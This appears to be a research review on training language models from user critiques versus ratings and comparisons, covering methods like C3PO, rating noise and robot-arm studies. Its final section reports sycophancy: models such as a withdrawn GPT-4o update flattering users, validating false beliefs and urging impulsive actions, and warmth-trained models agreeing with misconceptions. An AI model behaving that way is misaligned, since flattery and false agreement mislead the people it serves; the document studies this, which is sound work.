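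Stranges and Yang trained versions of Llama 3 8B on text-based scores, ordinary ratings and random judgements, then compared 1,000 answers from each version with those of the original model. The version trained on text-based scores won 52.0% of the time, the one trained on ordinary ratings 50.1%, and the one trained on random judgements 49.9%. The differences were not statistically significant, so the results don't settle whether text-based scores train a better model than ordinary ratings. The judge was a language model throughout, so the method remains untested with human comments.

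The model in training learns only which answer ranked higher, but the developer can still read the text behind each score, which helps when a ranking looks wrong.

### Attribute scores that users can weight

A developer can avoid a single overall score by rating answers on several attributes and letting each user decide how much each one counts. Jin and colleagues mention several personalisation methods that condition a model on more than one reward in this way. With two attributes, the total is the familiar weighted sum:

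r = w × brevity + (1 − w) × detail.

Suppose the original answer about the boiler scores 0.3 for brevity and 0.9 for detail, and the revision scores 0.8 and 0.5. With w = 0.3, the original scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.59. With w = 0.7, the revision does, 0.71 to 0.48. A model trained with many different weights can serve both users without further training.

Weights differ from critiques in several ways. A user can set them before seeing any answer, and they state exactly how much brevity is worth in lost detail. However, they cover only the attributes the developer chose to score. A critique can name any attribute, but it needs an answer to react to and leaves the trade-off open. (When Chang and colleagues used steering error as a reward, as described earlier, the user's request set target levels, not weights.)

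A system can also use critiques to set the weights. If "too long" means that the tenant would prefer the revision, w must be above 0.44, and the system could raise it past that value. The robot-arm study described earlier similarly learned a user's weights from critiques. For a language model, this would keep the direction of the critique explicit and let users inspect and correct what the system had learned about them.

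### When "be briefer" shortens everything

Suppose the tenant tells the assistant to be briefer in emails, and the developer trains the model on this. If the model then also cuts its explanations of tenancy law to two sentences, it has overgeneralised, which means that it has applied the feedback where it doesn't belong. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, showed that this happens with several common training methods, and proposed one called C3PO to prevent it. For each piece of feedback, C3PO builds three sets of training data:

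- **In-scope** requests are ones the feedback covers, such as "Write an email asking for a repair". The model answers each request, then revises its answer to follow the feedback. The two versions form a preference pair.
- **Near-scope** requests look similar but are not covered, such as "Explain how email filters work". The model's original answers are stored unchanged.
- **Out-of-scope** requests have nothing to do with the feedback, such as a question about the Haitian revolution. Here too, the original answers are stored unchanged.

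GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope requests, and the out-of-scope requests come from an existing collection. The near-scope requests are meant to stop the model from learning a shortcut, such as being brief whenever a request contains the word "email".

The training loss has one term for each set:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope).

The first term is the DPO penalty, which favours the revised answers. L_SFT is the negative log of the probability that the model gives its original answers, so it grows if the model drifts from them. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training resists this drift.

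Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which GPT-4 wrote. For requests the feedback applied to, they measured how much better the new answers followed it, where 1 is the best possible score. For all other requests, they measured how much the answers changed in either direction, where 0 is best. The overall score averages the first number and one minus the second.

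| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes answers elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Same, plus unchanged answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

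Mistral 7B followed the feedback somewhat less closely after C3PO training than when given the feedback in a prompt, but its answers changed far less where the feedback didn't apply. The prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant, which the model often failed to do. Current models would probably judge relevance better, so C3PO's advantage there may now be smaller.

The poor result for DPO alone points to a risk in training on revised answers as preference pairs. Every pair in this experiment pushed the model in the same direction, and nothing in the data indicated how far it should move. The thousands of different complaints in a dataset such as WildFeedback may partly cancel out, but a model personalised for one tenant would get the same few critiques repeatedly.

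A model can follow new feedback without losing the effect of earlier feedback. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate LoRA, a compact add-on also used for image sliders, for each piece of feedback. When they added two LoRAs, the model followed both pieces about as well as it had followed each alone. They tried only ten pairs, though, and a user might accumulate dozens of critiques, some contradictory.

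C3PO also had an easier task than a system that learns from ordinary conversation. Its test feedback was written to apply only in certain contexts, as in "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The tenant's "too long, be more direct" doesn't specify a context, so it might apply to this answer, to all legal questions or to everything the assistant writes. GPT-4 would have to guess the scope before writing the in-scope requests, and C3PO would then train the model to follow that guess even if it was wrong.

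Later methods have focused mostly on learning more from feedback and less on limiting where it applies. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems on written feedback, summarizes the field and lists limiting feedback's effect on unrelated contexts as one line of work. The more recent studies it describes combine critiques with numerical rewards and learn from successful revisions, as Song and colleagues do.

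Personas could help limit a preference to the situations where it applies, because a written description can include conditions such as "brief in emails, detailed on legal questions". Jin and colleagues found users whose preferences varied by subject, such as wanting step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick takeaways in everyday advice. Self-distillation accounts for context differently, by computing every score within the conversation where the user complained. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect a request for a more formal work email to make future work emails more formal. They did not test whether the model's other writing stays the same, and general benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a change, because a model can become stiffer in every reply without getting more questions wrong.

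## Do critiques reveal what users want more reliably than ratings or comparisons?

Systems may learn what a person wants more accurately from critiques than from pairwise comparisons, but the most direct evidence is a robotics study with ten participants. Nobody appears to have tested whether people give the same critique twice. In a chatbot study with 14 participants, a slider and a series of choices between outputs both matched users' stated preferences better than a system that inferred those preferences from their messages.

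"Reliable" can mean three things here:

- **Repeatability:** a person who sees the same output again gives the same answer.
- **Agreement:** different forms of feedback on the same outputs lead to the same conclusion.
- **Accuracy:** a system that learns from the feedback produces what the person wants.

Repeatability is worth little by itself. A tenant who presses thumbs up under every email is perfectly repeatable, and the developer learns nothing.

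### Do people give the same answer twice?

People often rate the same thing differently on different days. Recommender-system researchers have long measured this inconsistency as noise, for example in *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009). Kluver and colleagues' repeated ratings, described earlier, suggest that this noise removes most of the information a fine-grained rating scale could carry.

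Ratings of chatbot answers can be especially unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of scores in which the same person had rated identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by 15 points or more. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

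They then classified 44 large differences between scores for the same text. They judged that 57% involved answers too bland for anyone to have a real preference, such as greetings, and another 32% involved answers that a person could reasonably see in two ways. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

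Averaging many people's scores cancels random errors but not a bias they share. In a second dataset, people scored how harmful various requests were, and the less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this gap, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent.

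*Comparisons Instead of Ratings* (Jones, Brun and Boyer, 2011) found that comparisons were almost 20% more stable over time than ratings in a recommender system. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for AI answers. People compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with facts about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few repeats this gap could be chance.

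If each person has a fixed favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, with independent errors, their two choices will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Each choice then conveys only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for an error-free choice. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the study also counted a switch to "about the same" as a mismatch.

Errors on close pairs seem to harm training most. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on comparisons after swapping some of the winners and losers. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. If people are least consistent when two answers are close, as the repeated choices suggest, their errors will tend to fall on the pairs where errors do the most harm.

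None of the critique studies described earlier reports asking the same person to critique the same output twice. The closest evidence comes from judgements that describe text without evaluating it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Each annotator's answers were highly stable. Agreement between annotators was much lower, at 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance.

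A critique includes a judgement of this kind. The tenant who asks for "more formal" has noticed that the draft is casual. If that judgement is as stable as the similarity ratings, one person's critiques might be fairly repeatable even when people disagree about what "formal" means. But the tenant is also expressing a wish, which may be less stable.

In this test, a low repeat rate would not prove that critiques are unreliable, but a high rate of contradictions would be a bad sign. The tenant in the earlier example chose among four critiques with probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Even if this tenant's tastes never changed, the same critique would come up twice only 44% of the time. About 14% of the pairs would be contradictions, such as "more formal" and then "less formal". The rest would concern different attributes and could be compatible, such as "more formal" on Monday and "shorter"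 on Thursday.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that ratings and comparisons of the same answers often conflict. They had people rate individual answers by a small language model from 1 to 7, and separately had people compare pairs of those answers, with "equal" as an option. They then turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of 500 pairs.

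| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the conflicts involve ties. For 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners for only 14%. Ties are common in the ratings because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which leaves few possible scores to distinguish them.

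The agreement is still poor. Ratings and comparisons would match for about 33% of pairs by chance. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

However, the change of format may not have caused these conflicts. The people who compared the answers were apparently not always the people who had rated them, so the conflicts include ordinary differences of opinion. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%, so two groups of people using the same format might have disagreed about as much.

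The feedback format seems to influence what people pay attention to. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

The format judges use also affects which training method looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When the judges made comparisons, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for comparisons and 5.0 for ratings. A test of critiques could have the same problem, since a model trained on "more formal" may look better to judges who score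 formality than to judges who score the whole email.

Newer studies fit the view that ties cause much of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two people, one called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they usually agreed.

People also tend to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports this for experts judging aesthetic quality. One reason is that people use rating scales differently. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judging image captions were also faster and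 more consistent with one another when comparing than when rating.

The interface also affects how often people make mistakes. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a tool for comparing groups of robot behaviours at once. Experts made mistakes in 10.8% of their judgements with this tool and in 12.8% with ordinary pairs. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) recommends combining ratings and comparisons, because ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are better for ordering the top contenders.

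Agreement between people is the wrong goal for personal taste, because two tenants who want different emails should give different feedback. A better-controlled version of Bansal and colleagues' test would have the same people rate, compare and critique the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides part of the data needed, with 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs, but no critiques.

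### How can a reward model learn from "move farther from the stove"?

The third meaning, accuracy, matters most in practice, but few studies test whether critiques are more accurate than another form of feedback. In the WhittleSearch experiments, searches usually reached a known picture faster when the feedback named a change than when it marked images. The recommender studies mostly compared one critiquing system with another. The robot-arm study by Yang and colleagues compares critiques with pairwise choices most directly.

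Their system first has to learn what phrases such as "move farther from the stove" mean. It does this by representing movements and sentences as vectors in a shared latent space. Each training example is a pair of movements, A and B, with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference, so "move faster" can describe a pair even if the user would like the robot to slow down.

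Let φ_A and φ_B be the vectors for the two movements and ψ the vector for the sentence. The penalty for each example is

log(1 + e^−ψ·(φ_B − φ_A)).

It is small when the sentence vector points the same way as the step from A to B. After training, the sentence vector pointed the right way for 83–85% of new examples in simulation.

The system can then estimate the result of a critique without the robot performing the improved movement. If the user watches a movement with vector φ and gives a critique with vector ψ, the improved movement should lie near φ + ψ. Here the critique's vector is added to the item's vector, whereas the film recommender added it to the user's.

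The reward model learns from two kinds of imagined comparison, both scored with the Bradley-Terry formula.

- **Explicit part:** the user prefers the imagined movement to the one the robot made. Otherwise the user wouldn't have asked for the change.
- **Implicit part:** the user prefers the imagined movement to the results of other critiques. The user could have said "move faster" but chose to mention the stove.

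Suppose the reward model gives the original movement a score of 1, the one farther from the stove a score of 2, and a faster one a score of 1.5. The explicit penalty is log(1 + e^−1) = 0.31, and the implicit penalty is log(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.47. Training lowers both by raising the score for distance from the stove. The explicit penalty uses the direction of the critique, and the implicit penalty uses the user's choice of attribute, which provided the extra bits in the earlier calculation. In simulation, using both penalties worked better than using either alone.

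The reward model is a neural network, so unlike a plain weighted sum, it can learn that more speed is better when the arm is moving slowly but worse when it is already moving fast.

The method captures little about how much change a user wants. Training keeps every sentence vector close to a length of 1 and every movement vector no longer than about 1, so "slightly farther" and "much farther" produce steps of similar size. These steps are large compared with the movement vectors and may lead to a point that matches no movement the arm can make.

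In simulations with two robot arms, the reward model learned faster from critiques than from comparisons. The setup favoured critiques because the simulated user tended to mention the change that would help most, which is what the implicit part assumes. Real people may not choose the most helpful change as often.

### What happened when people taught the robot?

Yang and colleagues then asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 critiques and 20 comparisons, and half of the group started with comparisons. For a critique, they watched one movement and typed a suggestion. For a comparison, they watched two and picked one. After every five responses, the system showed the best available movement according to what it had learned, and the person rated it.

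Over the whole session, people gave significantly higher ratings to the movements learned from critiques than to those learned from comparisons. In a survey afterwards, the critique method scored 23.9% higher on average. Critiques also took 11.3% less time per query, including typing. That saving is modest given that people watched one movement instead of two, so typing must have used up much of the time they saved.

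| Satisfied with the method's... | Critiques | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

More people found comparisons convenient, probably because picking a winner takes less thought than working out what to say. The time per critique also varied more from movement to movement.

The average rating for the critique method fell between the fifth query and the tenth for no clear reason, although the system had twice as much feedback by then. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after the fifth query may have been too high by chance, since the group was small and opinions varied widely. People may also have been lenient at first, when they had watched the robot only five times. The study tested neither explanation. Both involve noise or drift in the absolute ratings it used to compare the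 two methods.

The task also suited critiques. The instructions told people to want the spoon picked up and the pan avoided, so only the preferred speed was their own choice. The movements used to train the latent space varied in speed, distance from the pan and success at the task, so the system had already been trained on the attributes people were likely to mention. Emails can differ in far more ways, many of them soft attributes. The comparisons used random pairs, and the system would have learned more from each answer if it had chosen the pairs well.

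*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback that combines critiques with comparisons. Annotators watched two robot movements, named the attributes that mattered, such as speed or carefulness, and picked a winner on each. This helps when neither movement is better overall. In one task, a robot might put toast on a plate with its gripper, which is unhygienic, or use the spatula and drop the toast. An annotator who can only pick an overall winner can't record both faults.

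The reward model takes the attribute's name as an input, so it can give the same movement a high score for speed and a low score for hygiene. On four tasks with a real robot, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. Annotators also spent about half as long on each judgement, because they made several for every pair they watched. For the toast task, they made 1,477 judgements of 295 pairs, using 41 different labels.

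More judgements would help any method, so Torne and colleagues also ran simulations that gave overall comparisons the same number of judgements. Naming attributes then had a small advantage in one task, with success rates of 84% and 79%, and a large one in another task that rewarded speed. This suggests that naming attributes helps beyond providing extra labels. But the annotators still compared two movements each time, so the result supports adding attribute names to comparisons more than it supports critiquing a single output.

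### Sliders, choices and messages in a chatbot

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several interfaces that a language model can use to find out what a user likes. Fourteen people planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with a small open model, Gemma 2 9B. Each task involved one preference, such as budget versus luxury, which participants first rated from 1 to 10. Three of the interfaces controlled the strength of a steering vector.

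- With the **slider**, users set the strength themselves and could change it at any time.
- With **calibration**, users first chose between pairs of outputs written at different strengths. If they slightly preferred B, the system moved A's strength halfway towards B's. It repeated this two or three times and then fixed the setting.
- With **inference from messages**, users simply chatted. When a message expressed dissatisfaction, the system worked out the direction and adjusted the strength. "Too expensive" moved it towards budget.

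The fourth interface was the same chatbot without steering, so users could express their tastes only in prompts. Inferring tastes from messages is closest to learning from critiques, while calibration uses pairwise comparisons.

Bo and colleagues measured what the chatbot expressed by checking whether its answers resembled reviews of places at one end of the scale or the other, such as expensive or cheap restaurants. They then correlated this with the tastes people had stated at the start. They counted the interface a participant was most likely to use again as that person's favourite.

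| Interface | Correlation with stated taste | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.59 | 3 people |
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 people |
| Inference from messages | 0.26 | 5 people |
| Prompting only | 0.11 | 0 people |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant. The first two were, with p below 0.001, but a correlation of 0.46 across 14 data points could not give a p-value that low. The analysis must have counted several answers from each conversation separately, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

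Calibration's first place is also puzzling, because the strength it set barely correlated with what the chatbot then expressed (0.04). In one case, calibration resulted in a preference for budget gifts for a participant who wanted luxury, and the participant kept asking for things like "reputable or designer options". Some of the match with people's tastes may therefore come from what they typed after calibration had failed. The slider is easier to interpret, because its setting correlated with the output (0.54) and came closest to people's stated tastes.

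The poor result for inference from messages is weak evidence against critiques. The system used a simple sentiment-based rule, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge may have missed much of what people meant. It also started from a neutral setting, which put it at a disadvantage to calibration. They also call the prompting baseline relatively weak because users got no help with their prompts. A current frontier model would probably follow both prompts and complaints much better.

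Matching a user's stated taste doesn't guarantee satisfaction. None of the steered interfaces differed significantly from plain prompting in user satisfaction. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly found that when models were told to use personal facts wherever possible, people preferred the personalised answer 35% of the time and the impersonal one 49% of the time.

No single form of feedback is likely to suit everyone, because participants' preferences depended on how much control they wanted. Those who favoured the slider liked deciding for themselves. One who preferred inference wanted to "just dump my thoughts and let the LLM handle what's going on". Another found it "judgy" when the chatbot displayed its guess about them. A participant who liked calibration said it avoided picking "a word that you and the AI are defining differently", which is the problem of soft attributes.

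### Is there a fixed preference to reveal?

All of these tests assume that people have a preference before anyone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often form one when asked. In a preference reversal, for instance, someone chooses A over B but rates B higher. If the question shapes the answer, no form of feedback simply reveals an existing preference.

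Such answers can still be useful. If a tenant chooses the formal email in 75% of situations, a learner can treat that as a weak preference for formality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading when the person is weighing real considerations, but not when the person has no opinion, as with the scores for "Hello", because then there is no preference to learn.

Critiques might have an advantage in that second case. A rating form requires a number even for a greeting, but a user who has no complaint can skip the critique. The advantage disappears if the interface requires an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey responses change dramatically when people can say "I don't know", and Basu and colleagues found in experiments with simulated drivers that this option can also help a learner.

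People may also name what is easy to say instead of what matters to them. In an experiment that Wu describes, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

Wu found something similar with AI answers. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, that page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The page did not show both answers again, so they may simply have forgotten two unfamiliar texts they cared little about. Even so, their explanations for the swapped answers were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a developer could not have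 told them apart.

This is a serious problem for methods that train on reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds people's explanations to their comparisons so that a robot's reward model relies less on accidental features. Made-up explanations could introduce new errors.

A critique is easier to check than an explanation of a past choice, because the system can act on it. If the tenant says a draft is too casual, the assistant can make it more formal and ask whether the new version is better. A tenant who repeatedly asks for "more formal" and then prefers the original has probably named the wrong attribute. Basu and colleagues' participants passed a version of this test, mostly preferring the driving style learned with their stated reasons. But the check is itself a pairwise comparison, so it has all the noise described above, and it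 can't reveal a problem the user never thought to mention.

Critiques also depend on the example in front of the user. Torne and colleagues saw this when a robot was learning to fold shorts. The annotator first judged whether each fold happened, then began to judge wrinkles and alignment once the robot could fold reliably. The annotator may have wanted the same things throughout, while the most urgent fault changed. A learner that treated the early feedback as complete would not have learned that wrinkles mattered.

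The example can also change what the user wants, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the tenant's first draft has a formality of 0.1, and the tenant asks for more until it reaches 0.6. If the first draft were at 0.9, the same tenant might ask for less and stop at 0.8. The critiques would be sincere in both cases, but the learner would get two different targets. Ratings and comparisons have a similar problem, since an average email looks better after a bad one, but a critique is by definition relative to the draft.

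Developers can reduce the effect by varying the starting point, as Medlar and colleagues did with the random numbers in their jelly-bean test. An assistant could sometimes begin with a casual draft and sometimes with a formal one. If the tenant's critiques end at the same point from both drafts, the learner has good evidence of a stable target. If they stop at 0.6 from one and 0.8 from the other, the gap shows how much the starting draft affects the result, and the learner should treat anything in between as acceptable.

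## Do critiques make models less sycophantic?

Nobody appears to have tested whether models trained on critiques are less sycophantic than models trained on comparisons, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that critiques of style, such as "shorter", do little to encourage flattery, while critiques such as "more supportive" can lead a model to agree with false claims. Switching to critiques would also not remove all sycophancy, because models can become sycophantic before developers train them on any ratings or comparisons.

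Advocates of critiques can argue that thumbs ratings reward flattery. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that a broken boiler entitles them to stop paying rent, and the assistant agrees. Training on a thumbs up from the pleased tenant would reinforce the agreement, but training on the critique "shorter" would not.

This argument is weaker if ratings are not the main cause of sycophancy, if users often ask for flattery, or if they don't notice the flattery they would want removed.

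### Do ratings and comparisons cause sycophancy?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and models learn this preference from their feedback. Sharma and colleagues gave this explanation early support in 2024. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities, according to the summary in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026).

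The best-known case of sycophancy is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

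User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised that users would be able to choose between personalities and steer the model with feedback in real time. Since several things changed at once, the case can't show how much the ratings contributed.

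Shapira and colleagues explain how a small bias in feedback can grow during training. In an idealised version of RLHF, training turns the original probability of each answer, π₀(y), into

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(β r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model agrees with the tenant's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers 0.5 higher than answers that correct the tenant. By the Bradley-Terry formula, such a gap arises if people choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. With β = 1, the model ends up agreeing 41% of the time, and with β = 4, 76% of the time. If the correcting answers scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would fall to 21% and 5%.

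Training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers score higher. The average score reliably predicts which will happen only when β is small, because with a large β, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Correcting answers usually had the higher average score, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers per question, the answers they kept became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

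#### How strong is the preference for agreement?

Human preference data contains a weaker bias toward agreement than the usual explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of human preferences. Agreeing with a valid claim is not sycophantic, so they had a language model assess the user's claims as well as the answers. The model rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging a claim to explicitly endorsing it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

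| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users judging answers to their own questions | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

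Some of the preference for agreement was justified. For valid factual claims, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

However, the results for invalid moral or interpersonal claims are less reassuring. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of feedback produces more sycophantic models, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. If they are right, critiques have the same weakness, since they also come from the person who asked.

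A small gap in the data can also grow when a model is trained on it, as in the example with the tenant's rent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so they could not measure this.

#### When does sycophancy appear?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released a copy after each stage. The tests measured whether a model gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. The table shows the average scores across the three models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

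| Test | After pre-training on general text | After fine-tuning on example answers | After training on preferences | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protecting self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the sycophancy existed before preference training. That stage raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

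Preferences may still have had an indirect effect. Larger models already trained on preferences wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, so the small models may have copied a bias that began in that training. The preferred answers in the small models' own training data were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, as measured from the models' activations.

Developers usually collect feedback on a model that has already been trained on example answers. If that model flatters people, thousands of critiques asking for shorter or more formal answers won't necessarily stop it.

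The training method can also reintroduce ratings and comparisons. In the critique-training work described earlier, Jin and colleagues used a conventional reward model to choose which rewrites to keep, and Song and colleagues needed a reward for every answer. If the reward model gives agreement higher scores, a system that appears to learn only from critiques will still learn to agree.

### What if users ask for "more supportive"?

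People can have good reasons to want a supportive assistant. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) describes why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice. Some valued affirmation from chatbots because they didn't get comparable support from other people. One said that looking for affirmation as a trans man could be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic". Another participant distrusted chatbots for telling people what they wanted to hear and never questioning their behaviour.

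It is hard for a developer to provide the support without the false agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer while preserving its meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. This is close to training on revisions made in response to the single critique "warmer", except that no user had asked for the revisions.

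The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed an emotion or a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 points |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
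| User states a false belief | 11.0 points |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, with one exception, so a developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the problem. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the basic difference from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

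Training in the opposite direction did much less harm. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on "cold" rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The critique "too long, be more direct" describes a style similar to the cold one, so it is probably safer to train on than "warmer". However, the cold and warm rewrites may have differed in more than warmth, and neither experiment used critiques from real users.

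Prompting models to be warm, without training them, had smaller and less consistent effects, but it still lowered one model's performance by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, and that models could learn to combine them from examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

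#### Supportiveness as a grading rule

A request for support can also distort training when an automatic judge interprets it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to cause this problem, including supportiveness and empathy. Claude Opus wrote grading rules for each value and for its opposite, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small Llama model with each set of rules. Claude's instructions did not mention sycophancy, but its rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position".

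For all 20 values, training for more of the value led to more inappropriate agreement than training for its opposite. The average rate was 39.9% when training for the value and 36.9% when training for its opposite, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. Supportiveness had the largest difference, at 6.0 points. Twenty values chosen at random had no consistent effect, so these results are evidence that training for some attributes can increase inappropriate agreement, but a poor guide to how often it does.

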